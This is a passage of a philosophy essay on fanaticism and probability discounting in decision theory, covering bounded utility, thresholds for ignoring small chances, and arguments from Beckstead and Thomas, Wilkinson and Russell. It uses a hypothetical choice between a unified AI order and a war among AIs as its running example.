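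A floor on utility makes war much easier to evaluate when it might end in a fate worse than extinction. On the unlimited scale, a 10⁻²⁹ chance of 10⁵² miserable lives lowered the value of war by a million units. With a floor at −100, it lowers the value by at most 10⁻²⁷. An added 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fate would lower it by about 0.1, which is significant beside the 0.25 lost to extra extinction risk but doesn't overwhelm it.

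The same flattening encourages desperate gambles. Suppose people face 1,000 units of misery for certain. They could instead take a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of painless extinction and 10³⁵ units of misery otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of −99.99, slightly better than the certain misery, even though it will almost surely multiply the suffering by 10³². Kosonen also gives a mirror image of the headache case, in which the chance of one extra lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives. Beckstead and Thomas think limits on badness are even less plausible than limits on goodness, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

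One reply is to keep the ceiling and drop the floor. The case for war relies on a huge possible gain, so a ceiling alone defeats it at 10⁻³⁰. But without a floor, tiny chances of enormous suffering count in full again. The 10⁻²⁹ chance of miserable lives again counts a million units against war, and the ceiling prevents any possible gain from making up for them. If the unified order instead has the larger chance of such a future, war comes out better by a similar margin, whatever its effect on the risk of extinction.

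The other reply is to set the floor much further below zero than the ceiling is above it. With a floor at −10 million, a person could distinguish between very different degrees of horror and still refuse to let one-in-a-googol risks govern their choices. But an added chance of 1 in 40 million of the worst outcomes would then count as much as the whole added risk of extinction. The floor also needs a justification, as the ceiling does. A person who defends the ceiling by appeal to the continuity axiom must justify the floor too, because the axiom requires both limits on utility for the same reason.

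## Ignoring very small probabilities

A ceiling on utility limits how much recovery can be worth. Probability discounting instead treats any chance below some threshold as zero in decisions, whatever is at stake. In the running example, the 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery then counts as zero and only the extra risk of extinction remains, so the unified order is better. The idea has a long history and sounds like common sense, but it is hard to turn into a rule that gives sensible results.

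### Where to draw the line

In a 1714 letter to his fellow mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg game, proposed ignoring very small probabilities. Kosonen quotes his advice that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Each possible ending of the game adds $1 to its expected value, so someone who ignores endings with a chance below 1 in 10,000 counts the first 13 and would pay only about $13 to play.

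The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from the 18th-century French naturalist Buffon. He took it to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same century, chose 1 in 144,768. That was the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought nobody would worry about.

Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) argues that a rational person may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but doesn't have to. Monton (2019) thinks people should ignore them. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that maximising expected utility will sometimes lead people to make choices that needlessly and very probably leave them poor and close to death. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands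 tails 51 times in a row, but he allows other people to choose a different one within reason.

The simplest way to apply a threshold, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, is to delete every outcome whose probability is below it, scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compare expected values. If conflict offers a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery, deleting that outcome leaves even odds of extinction and disempowered survival. The expected value of conflict then falls from about 100,000 to 0.5, which is less than the unified order's 0.75.

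| Threshold | Preferred at 1 in 20 | Preferred at 1 in 10,000 | Preferred at 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | conflict | either (exactly on the line) | unified order |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | conflict | conflict | unified order |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | conflict | conflict | unified order |

If the chance of recovery is exactly 1 in 10,000, the verdict under Buffon's threshold depends on whether the rule ignores chances at the threshold or only those below it. The expected value of war is about 10³¹ if the chance counts and 0.5 if it doesn't. A vague threshold might soften this jump, but a discounter (someone who ignores small probabilities) still reasons like a fanatic about chances above the threshold. Under Monton's threshold, for example, a 1 in a quadrillion chance would permit war if recovery were worth more than about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ units, and Bostrom's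 estimate is far higher. Acting on a chance just above the threshold seems hardly less objectionable than acting on one just below it.

On Newberry's lower estimate of 10³⁰ future lives, Monton's threshold makes no difference. The break-even chance is then about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so expected value theory already rejects war at every chance Monton would ignore. Smith's version may not apply to this choice because, according to Kosonen, Smith holds that the threshold might not cover prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and the running example has three.

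Buffon's reason for choosing 1 in 10,000 is also open to doubt. A daily risk of that size adds up to about 3.6% over a year, and many people who ignore it on any given day buy life insurance. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts, which people can see as reducing their overall risk of dying on the road. Ignoring a chance on a single occasion is therefore weak evidence that people think it is worth nothing.

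A different defence is that the estimates are unreliable. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those of a long run of coin tosses, from low subjective probabilities. The probability of human recovery is subjective, and an estimate like 10⁻³⁰ may be little more than noise. But such an estimate could be too low as easily as too high, and even a slight doubt about it can raise the overall probability well above Monton's threshold.

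### The risk that a collider destroys the Earth

Physicists faced a real dispute about thresholds when Brookhaven, a US laboratory, prepared to run a new particle collider. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary matter until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars don't seem to be turning into strange matter.

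Dar and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe over ten years below 2 × 10⁻⁸ and described this limit as safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this limit still allows for an expected 120 deaths. Busza and colleagues had described limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they removed such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

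These figures were upper limits, so the true risk could have been far lower, and Busza's group thought that physical theory ruled out the catastrophe. Kent asked how low a limit would have to be to reassure people without relying on theory. Based on a comparison with established policy on radiation hazards, he concluded that the risk should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are ignored. Including them could lower the figure by many orders of magnitude.

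Buffon's threshold would have settled the dispute in favour of Dar's group, because 2 × 10⁻⁸ is far below it. Under Monton's threshold, the same risk is 40 million times too large to ignore. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold to dismiss a 1 in 20,000 chance of human recovery must also dismiss a 1 in 20,000 risk that an experiment destroys the Earth. Few people would accept that, but a threshold low enough to count that risk would also count the chance of recovery, so it would no longer rule out the war.

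Kent also objected that the people who ran the experiments chose the scientists who judged the risk, and that those scientists applied their own standards. The physicist Arthur Compton had reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but Kent found no calculation that could have produced such an estimate. The objection about people applying their own standards could also be made against Monton's personal thresholds. Kosonen finds those thresholds reasonable for someone's own preferences but less so in ethics, and a war among AIs would put everyone at risk.

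### A chance that consists of a hundred routes

Suppose that people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery after a war, made up of 100 separate routes with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. In one, the winning AI's power supply fails. In another, a losing AI arms its human allies. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each route ignores them all and chooses the unified order. Someone who agrees on every fact but applies the threshold to the total chance chooses war.

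Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states of the world can't avoid this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities. The most natural reply is to group outcomes by how good they are. Kosonen considers a rule that treats two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. All 100 routes lead to a recovery worth V, so the rule treats them as a single outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000.

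But the running example assumes that every recovery is equally good. If each route led to a slightly different number of future lives, there would be 100 outcomes again. Kosonen imagines a dart thrown at a board on which every point has a different utility. The chance of hitting any particular point may be zero, so a discounter would have to ignore every possible result of the throw.

Tarsney mentions a more careful rule, which deletes the least probable outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold. With Buffon's figure, it deletes only 10 of the 100 routes and leaves a 9 in 10,000 chance of recovery. But the result still depends on how people describe the other outcomes. Suppose recovery is a single outcome with a chance of 9 in 100,000. If disempowered survival is also a single outcome, recovery is the least probable outcome and the rule deletes it. Now suppose someone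 divides survival into a million slightly different kinds of life under AI rule, each with a chance of about 1 in 2 million. Deleting 200 of these reaches the threshold, so the rule keeps recovery and war has the higher expected value.

### Small differences between larger chances

Suppose that recovery has a 3% chance under the unified order and a 3.001% chance under conflict. A rule that ignores very improbable outcomes still counts recovery in both cases. The difference is only 1 in 100,000, but if recovery is worth 10³⁵ units, it adds 10³⁰ units to the expected value of conflict. The rule therefore favors war, even though it would ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of recovery under conflict if the chance under the unified order were zero.

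To deal with such cases, Kosonen considers ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that determines the outcome of each option. For example, there might be a 3% chance that a hidden flaw in the AIs would let people recover under either future, and a further 0.001% chance that people would recover only after a war. This approach, called state discounting, ignores the 0.001%. Recovery is then equally likely under both options, so the extinction risk makes the unified order the better choice.

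This works only if the two 3% chances depend on the same facts. People might instead recover after a war because the AIs had wrecked one another, and under the unified order because the ruler had freed them. If these possibilities are independent, there is about a 2.9% chance that people would recover only after a war, and about the same chance that they would recover only under the unified order. Both states are probable enough to count, so the slightly higher chance of recovery after a war favours war. State discounting can therefore give opposite verdicts on options with exactly the same probabilities, depending on whether their outcomes are independent.

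### When an improvement counts as a loss

Statewise dominance is the principle that an option should count as better than another if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in some possible case. Naive discounting violates this principle because it ranks a ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than no ticket. An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that the ticket ranks higher.

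Kosonen shows that tie-breaking isn't enough. Her example uses sums of money, but we can construct a similar one using Buffon's threshold and two plans for fighting the same war.

| Cases out of 100,000 | 49,996 | 4 | 4 | 49,996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | survival | survival | recovery | extinction |
| Second plan | survival | recovery | recovery | extinction |

The second plan is better in the second column and the same everywhere else. But its chance of recovery, 8 in 100,000, is still below the threshold, so the rule deletes those cases and leaves exactly even odds of survival and extinction. For the first plan, the rule deletes 4 cases and leaves 50,000 cases of survival out of 99,996, which is slightly better than even. The rule therefore ranks the first plan higher, with no tie to break. Turning four cases of survival into recovery has lowered the plan's ranking because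 the rule counts survival and ignores recovery.

State discounting avoids this result by deleting the two middle columns for both plans, after which the tie-breaker selects the second plan. But it can produce circular preferences when a person compares options two at a time. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and a discounter ignores states with a chance below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

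A beats B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and has an expected value of $20. B beats C, because C pays less except on the number 1, which has only a 1% chance and is therefore ignored. C beats A, because they differ on the number 2, so the numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states whose 1% chances are each too small to count, and C pays $1 more in all other cases.

Considering all three options at once removes the circular ranking, but then adding C makes B the best option, even though A beats B when only those two are available. If people reasoned this way about AI, the possibility of a third future that nobody would choose could change their preference between conflict and the unified order.

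### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids the problems with dividing outcomes and with dominance. The discounter orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a fixed share of the probability at each end, say 1 in 10,000, and takes the expected value of the rest. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference. If recovery has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the cut leaves 9 in 10,000 whether there is one route to recovery or a hundred. The two war plans tie after the cut, but the second wins if the discarded tails break ties, as Tarsney suggests.

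In the running example, tail discounting ignores a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery but gives a 1 in 20 chance nearly its full weight. It also ignores very unlikely fates worse than extinction. This removes the tiny chances of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes that made the fanatic's choice unstable. Larger chances of such outcomes still count.

But cutting the tails doesn't remove small differences between larger chances. It reduces 3% and 3.001% by the same amount, so conflict still has the higher expected value. In Tarsney's example, the risk of human extinction can be reduced from a half to very slightly less, and someone who cuts off the tails is just as fanatical as someone who doesn't.

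His remedy for this, quantile discounting, compares two options position by position along the line-up. Extinction fills the bottom 50% under conflict but only the bottom 25% under the unified order, so the unified order is better over a quarter of the line-up. Conflict is better only over a stretch of 0.001%, just below the 97th percentile, where it leads to recovery and the unified order leads to survival. Since that stretch is shorter than the threshold, the method ranks the unified order higher, however valuable recovery is.

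Quantile discounting leads to circular preferences of its own. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and quantile discounters are certain of a future worth 10,001 units. Someone offers them a trade that adds 1 unit whatever happens but takes away 10,001 units if a random number between 1 and 10,000 turns out to be 1. They accept, because the loss affects only one case in 10,000. The next trade is the same except that the loss occurs if the number is 2, and so on. After 10,000 trades, every number brings a loss, so they have gained 10,000 units and lost 10,001 for certain, which they consider worse than the future they started with.

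Tarsney proves that any rule that never lets small shifts in probability outweigh a sure improvement leads to a circle like this, unless there is a best possible outcome or people sometimes fail to prefer a better certain outcome to a worse one. He adds that with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ the circle would have at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could easily exploit it. That makes the problem less urgent in practice, though the preferences are still inconsistent.

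Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore either gives fanatical verdicts, as tail discounting does, or leads to circular preferences, as quantile discounting does. Letting the threshold change with the context leads to one or the other as well. In the choice about AI conflict, if the unified order also offers a substantial chance of recovery, someone who ignores small probabilities must accept a fanatical verdict, or circular preferences if they insist on ignoring the difference between the two chances.

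### Small chances that add up

Isaacs (2016), in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*, objects that ignoring small probabilities goes wrong when people make several choices over time. Suppose people under AI rule can make each day slightly more pleasant with an act of defiance that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of provoking the AIs to kill everyone. Using Buffon's threshold, they would ignore the risk every day, but over a century the chance of extinction would reach about 31%. Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. As Kent noted, their limit on the risk over ten years is consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth over the longer period.

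Smith and Monton reply that people should assess relevantly similar choices together, so that the daily risk counts as a 31% risk. This reply covers a long series of similar acts, but small risks can also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is tiny, so the shot is better for everyone who ignores such small chances, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

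A harder problem is the money pump, a sequence of choices that leaves a person with a sure loss. Kosonen says it arises because combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a member of the ruling AI coalition will one day rebel and offer people a war with a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery. If that happens, a discounter with Buffon's threshold will count the 1 in 1,000 chance and choose war.

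Today, however, the chance that the rebel appears and the war leads to recovery is only 1 in 100,000, which the discounter ignores. The extra chance of extinction is 1 in 400, which still counts. The discounter therefore wants to prevent the later choice and will give up as much as 0.0025 units of value to remove the option. But they could keep the peace without giving up anything, by refusing the war if the rebel appeared. Someone who maximises expected value never has this problem, because the 1 in 100 chance of a rebellion reduces the weight of recovery and extinction by the same factor.

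Assessing similar choices together doesn't help here, since there is only one war to choose. The discounter could decide now to refuse and then stick to that decision, which decision theorists call resolute choice, but that means turning down the war on a day when it is better by their own rule. Kosonen shows that replacing the threshold with a rule to ignore whatever one knows won't happen leads to the same problem, because new evidence can take that knowledge away. She thinks fanaticism is vulnerable to money pumps too, so the problem doesn't show that people should go back to unlimited expected value.

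### Discounting and concern for the far future

Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities is not enough reason to dismiss the distant future, and so a vast recovered civilisation. The forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports her comparison of two ways to spend $10,000. Giving it to a malaria charity would save about 2.5 lives, while spending it on AI safety would reduce the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion. If 11 billion people lived at any one time for another 87,000 years, there would be about 12 trillion future people, so the AI safety spending would save an expected 1,200 lives, even if people never settled space or created digital minds.

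A future of this kind matters but is not large enough to justify war. On the same assumptions, a billion years on Earth would contain about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ lives, or 1.4 units in the running example. Even with a 1 in 20 chance of recovery, war is preferable only if recovery is worth more than 6 units. The case for war therefore requires a much larger future, or free lives that are far better than lives under AI rule.

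Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to treat space settlement or digital minds as too unlikely to count. But a discounter should apply the threshold to the chance that people recover and then create a vast future of this kind. If a recovered humanity has a 1% chance of doing so, a 1 in 20 chance of recovery means a 1 in 2,000 chance of a vast future, which counts under all three thresholds. A 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery means a one in a million chance, which counts only under Monton's.

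Another difficulty is that no single donor is likely to make a difference. The 1 in 10 billion chance in Kosonen's comparison is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. She answers with a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it. She therefore argues that people should consider what they can achieve as a group, and she estimates that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

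The size of a person's influence also affects the choice between war and the unified order. Suppose, in the version with a 1 in 20 chance of recovery, that people apply Buffon's threshold to the difference they each make. Someone who could decide the matter alone would choose war. By supporting war, someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding it would add 5 in 100,000 to the chance of recovery, which they would ignore, and 25 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, which they would count. They would therefore support the unified order. Someone with a 1 in a million chance would ignore both. Under expected value theory, all three would prefer war.

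If 10,000 people each had a one in a million chance of changing the outcome, their combined chance would be about 1 in 100, and as a group they would favour war again. A person's preference would then depend on how many others were working for the same future, even if they never met. A reader of the forum summary objects that someone who cares only about how well things turn out should compare only the options they have, which don't include what a whole group could do. Anyone who accepts both this objection and Buffon's threshold has no reason to work for either future, except to break ties.

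## Arguments that fanaticism is correct

Several philosophers have tried to give people who reject expected value theory other reasons to accept fanaticism, using premises that seem hard to deny. Wilkinson argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has consequences stranger than fanaticism itself.

### Small trades that lead to a long shot

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with a probability of only 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. Each swap seems worth making, because the prize grows so much while the chance hardly changes. After 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

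The story illustrates a trilemma, a choice between three unwelcome positions. A reckless theory is, roughly, a fanatical one. Under a timid theory, some trades of this kind are not worth making however large the prize, as happens when utility is bounded and near its ceiling. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

A theory must be timid, be reckless, or deny that "better than" is transitive. If it is not timid, a larger prize can make up for a small enough cut in probability. We can start with a sure gain and repeat this trade until we reach any chance above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the long shot at the end of this series is better than the sure gain at the start, so the theory is reckless.

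A series like this can lead from an ordinary gamble on war to a fanatical one. Suppose a person prefers war to the unified order when the chance of recovery is 1 in 20 and recovery is worth 10 units, which gives war an expected value of 0.95 against 0.75. The first step cuts the chance of recovery by 1% of its size, from 5% to 4.95%, and makes recovery more valuable. The lost probability goes to disempowered survival, so the risk of extinction stays at 50%. If the increase in value is large enough, the new war seems better than the old one. The chance of recovery falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 620 such steps and to 10⁻³⁰ after about 6,600. If each war is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, and therefore better than the unified order.

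One objection is that the series might never get that far, because the cuts that a larger prize can make up for might shrink as the chance approaches some threshold, say 1 in 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas reply that once the chance is close enough, one small cut brings it to the threshold and another takes it below. Anyone who won't go below the threshold must refuse one of those two cuts however large the prize becomes, which is timidity.

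Wilkinson, who uses almost the same argument, concedes that timidity may seem only a minor drawback. There may be a probability, perhaps vague or unknown, below which no prize can make up for the loss. But Wilkinson adds a dilemma about what happens when every value in a choice grows by the same factor.

On the scale with a ceiling of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an immense future has an expected utility of 0.1, so it is better than a certain small future worth 0.05. Multiplying all the values by 20 raises the small future's utility to 1 but leaves the gamble's expected utility at 0.1, because the immense future was already at the ceiling. The small future is now the better option, although the proportions between the values haven't changed. Wilkinson finds this arbitrary because the total view of value has no natural unit. Outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 20 and 40 on another,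 so he thinks only the proportions should affect the ranking.

A person can keep the ranking stable by refusing to give up any sure gain, however small, for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger one. But Wilkinson shows that there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. For example, if a person ignores chances below some threshold, a chance just above the threshold of saving one life counts for more than a chance just below it of saving 10⁵² lives.

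A defender of the ceiling can accept that the ranking changes, since the ceiling is meant to make people more cautious as the stakes grow. Wilkinson allows this for money, which is worth less to people the more they have, but not for value, because on the total view the trillionth good life adds as much as the first. People who limit utility instead of value can agree with him about the trillionth life and still deny that their willingness to take risks has to grow at the same rate.

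One can also approve every trade but reject the result by denying transitivity. Philosophers often discuss a similar series in which each life is slightly lower in quality but longer than the last. There, one can say that the lives at the two ends are good in such different ways that the comparisons between neighbours don't carry over. Beckstead and Thomas point out, though, that probability has no natural dividing line between high and low. Wilkinson adds that the best arguments against transitivity assume several kinds of moral value. Freedom and survival may be different kinds of value, but every war in the series offers the same freedom, and only the probability of getting it and the size of the future change.

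A person who preferred each new war to the one before it, but the first war to the final one, would also be easy to exploit. They would accept all 6,600 trades, pay a little to swap the final war for the first, and then be willing to make the same trades again.

If the argument succeeds, some recovered future is good enough to justify war at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. That future may be impossible, because the argument leaves open how much the prize must grow with each 1% cut in probability. Someone who follows expected value wants an increase of about 1% at each step and ends with a prize of about 5 × 10²⁹ units, far below the 10³⁵ in the example. Someone who wants 2% ends with more than 10⁵⁷ units, and someone who wants the devil's tenfold increase ends with about 10⁶⁵⁷⁶. The prize stays within 10³⁵ units only if an average increase of about 1.2% is enough.

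### Equal chances for every person

Another defence of fanaticism starts from a principle about individual people, called Anteriority. Under this principle, two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chance of existing and the same chance of each kind of life. Anteriority follows from two simpler ideas. The first is that how good an option is for someone depends only on how likely it makes each kind of life for that person, and the second is that options that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

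The argument combines Anteriority with transitivity and two other premises. One is that adding enough people with good lives can make any outcome better than any other. The other, Superdominance, is that an option is better than its alternative if all its possible outcomes are better than all the alternative's.

Suppose we must choose between certain disempowered survival and a 1 in 4 chance of recovery, with extinction otherwise. Suppose also that there are four equally likely cases and four groups of people who don't exist yet. Each group has 2 × 10¹⁷ members who would have good lives, so each group is worth 2 units.

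| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread plan | group A lives | group B lives | group C lives | group D lives |
| Gathered plan | all four groups live | nobody lives | nobody lives | nobody lives |

The spread plan produces 2 units in every case and certain survival produces 1, so the spread plan is better by Superdominance. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of a good life under both the spread plan and the gathered plan, so by Anteriority these plans are equally good. By transitivity, the gathered plan is also better than certain survival, even though it gives only a 1 in 4 chance of 8 units, with extinction otherwise. With 10³⁰ cases and 10³⁰ groups, the same reasoning favours a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery over certain survival, provided that enough people would live in the recovered future.

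Some people will reject the premise about adding lives. They may think that no number of new people could make up for the deaths of everyone now alive, or that we can't compare populations of different sizes at all.

Anteriority is also open to doubt, because it makes it irrelevant whether people flourish in the same cases or in different ones. The spread plan guarantees that somebody flourishes, while the gathered plan leaves nobody flourishing in three cases out of four. Similarly, suppose people can prepare only one of two escape routes from AI rule, each with a 50% chance of working. One works only if the universe also contains millions of flourishing civilisations, and the other works only if it contains nobody else. The choice makes no difference to any individual's chances. Yet it seems reasonable to prepare the route that works in an empty universe, because that makes a universe with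 no flourishing much less likely.

A defender of Anteriority will ask whom this preference benefits, since nobody's chances improve. In asking this, they assume we can identify the same person across possible futures. But nobody in the four groups exists yet, and it is unclear what would make someone born in one future identical to someone born in another. Mahtani's point that a person's prospects depend on how we describe them also applies here. We can call whichever group the spread plan turns out to favour "the lucky group". It is certain to live under the spread plan and has only a 1 in 4 chance under the gathered plan, so under this description the two plans don't give everyone the same chances.

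The premises also contradict each other once a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first group of people has one member, and each later group is twice as large as the one before. The first group always exists, the second exists only if there are at least two tosses, and so on. In the happy lottery, a group's members are happy if the tosses stop at the group's number and miserable if they stop later. In the miserable lottery, it is the other way round. Each happy life adds 1 and each miserable life subtracts 1.

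| Number of tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Total in the happy lottery | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 − 2 + 4 = 1 | −1 − 2 − 4 + 8 = 1 |
| Total in the miserable lottery | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 | 1 + 2 + 4 − 8 = −1 |

The pattern continues forever, so every outcome of the happy lottery is better than every outcome of the miserable one. By Superdominance, the happy lottery is therefore better. But the chance that the tosses stop at a given number equals the chance that they stop later. In both lotteries, then, each possible person is as likely to be happy as miserable, so by Anteriority the lotteries are equally good.

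A defender can save the argument for fanaticism by restricting Anteriority to prospects with finitely many outcomes, since the argument needs only finite cases. Many plausible rules hold for finite cases and fail for infinite ones. But the reason for accepting Anteriority, a concern for each individual's chances, does not depend on how many outcomes there are. If that concern misleads us in the infinite case, we have less reason to trust it in the finite one.

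If the restricted argument works, the recovered future must contain as many people as one group multiplied by the number of cases. On the total view, just over 10¹⁷ good lives outweigh disempowered survival, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery must bring just over 10⁴⁷ lives to be better than certain survival. The war adds only 25 percentage points of extinction risk, so it needs only a quarter as many, far fewer than Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵². But the premise about adding lives guarantees only that some number is enough. Someone who thinks it would take 10²³ new lives to make up for the loss of the survivors needs 2.5 × 10⁵² lives to justify the war, which is more than Bostrom's estimate.

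### Distant galaxies, ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Most people assume that events they can't influence make no difference to what they should do. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories violate this assumption in extreme ways. Their argument relies on Separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events, certain or uncertain, accompany both.

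Russell gives a simple way to derive fanaticism from a version of this principle. Suppose someone prefers guaranteed disempowered survival to a gamble with a 40% chance of a recovered future worth 4 units and a 60% chance of extinction. A distant galaxy that nobody here can affect will contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of value, depending on the same chance events that decide whether the gamble succeeds.

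| Chance | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Galaxy plus certain survival here | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Galaxy plus the gamble here | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both options guarantee a total of at least 1, but the gamble is more likely to reach 2, 3 or 4, with a 40% chance of reaching 4 against 20% for certain survival. Stochastic Dominance is the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Under this principle, the gamble is better once the galaxy counts. So the person must either change their mind because of a galaxy they can't affect or take the gamble in the first place. With about 10³⁰ columns instead of four, the same construction favours a 10⁻³⁰ chance of slightly more than 10³⁰ units over certain survival.

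Wilkinson's version takes its name from an old objection to the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it. On that view, prospective parents would need to study Egyptology, because how well the ancient Egyptians lived can affect whether having a child would raise or lower the average.

Some bounded scales have the same defect. On the arctangent scale with a ceiling of 100, the break-even chance of recovery is about 1 in 400 if nothing else in the universe has value, but about 1 in 4,000 if extinct civilisations elsewhere had lives worth 1,000 units. The chance drops because the value of one more unit shrinks faster than the remaining distance to the ceiling. Someone who thought recovery had a 1 in 1,000 chance would have to find out about those civilisations before choosing between war and the unified order.

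Wilkinson's Background Independence requirement rules this out. Under it, adding the same known amount of value to every outcome of both options must not change their ranking. The exponential curve satisfies it, at least for good outcomes, because past value reduces the weight of survival and recovery by the same proportion. Rules that ignore very small probabilities can also satisfy it.

But nobody knows exactly how much value the past contained, and Wilkinson argues that this uncertainty brings the problem back for anyone who satisfies Background Independence and doesn't prefer a tiny chance of an immense future to a sure unit of value. The sure unit helps the world reach a given level of total value only if the value of the past falls short of it by no more than 1 unit. The gamble, if it succeeds, helps however far short the past falls. If the possible values of the past are spread out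 widely enough, a shortfall of 1 unit or less is so unlikely that the gamble gives the better chance of reaching the level. When this holds for every level, the gamble is better by Stochastic Dominance.

This argument requires very wide uncertainty about the past, with probabilities that fall slowly as the possible pasts get better or worse. For a 1 in 10,000 chance, a spread of about 10,000 units is enough. For a 10⁻³⁰ chance, the spread must be about 10³⁰ units, or 10⁴⁷ lives. Wilkinson concedes that someone may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the troublesome kind of uncertainty. He still thinks it absurd that beliefs about Egypt could matter at all, and uncertainty about the whole universe could be much wider.

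His Indology objection is that this dependence leads to inconsistency. Archaeologists know less about the Indus Valley civilisation than about ancient Egypt. Suppose that all the relevant uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley and that years of excavation would remove it. Whatever the archaeologists found, Background Independence would then commit the person to judging the gamble no better than the sure unit. Until they dig, however, Stochastic Dominance requires the person to rank the gamble higher. In the AI case, a government might have to prefer war today while knowing that it would lose that preference whatever it discovered.

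If these objections succeed, rejecting fanaticism is inconsistent with principles that most people accept, and some possible recovered future would be valuable enough to justify war even if the chance of recovery were 10⁻³⁰. The objections don't imply that a future with 10⁵² lives would be valuable enough.

### When the principles contradict each other

Russell examines the distant-galaxy argument and the Indology objection, and finds that the general principles behind them count against fanaticism when unrestricted. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance.

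The proof uses lottery W, a version of the St Petersburg game that creates lives instead of paying dollars. Lotteries X and Y each create one life fewer than W at every stage, so by Stochastic Dominance W is better than either. By Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin toss can link the lotteries so that, in every outcome, one of X and Y creates one life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W. Together, X and Y then always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W.

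Wilkinson's Indology objection relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if an option would not be better than another whatever one learned, it isn't better now. Fanatics have to violate this principle. They prefer some lotteries of the St Petersburg kind to every prize that those lotteries could pay. Suppose two such lotteries are independent, and one has slightly larger prizes. That lottery is better. But whatever prize it turns out to pay, a fanatic who learns the result will prefer the other lottery, which is still undecided. Fanatics therefore also make judgments that they know they would reverse, so the objection doesn't favour fanaticism over its rivals.

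A defender can again restrict the principles to finitely many outcomes. The galaxy example needs only this restricted form of Separability, and Beckstead and Thomas say that modest violations of the general principle might be acceptable and that they object only to dramatic ones. Russell replies that if distant events sometimes do affect which option is better, we should have less trust in every case in our conviction that they can't.

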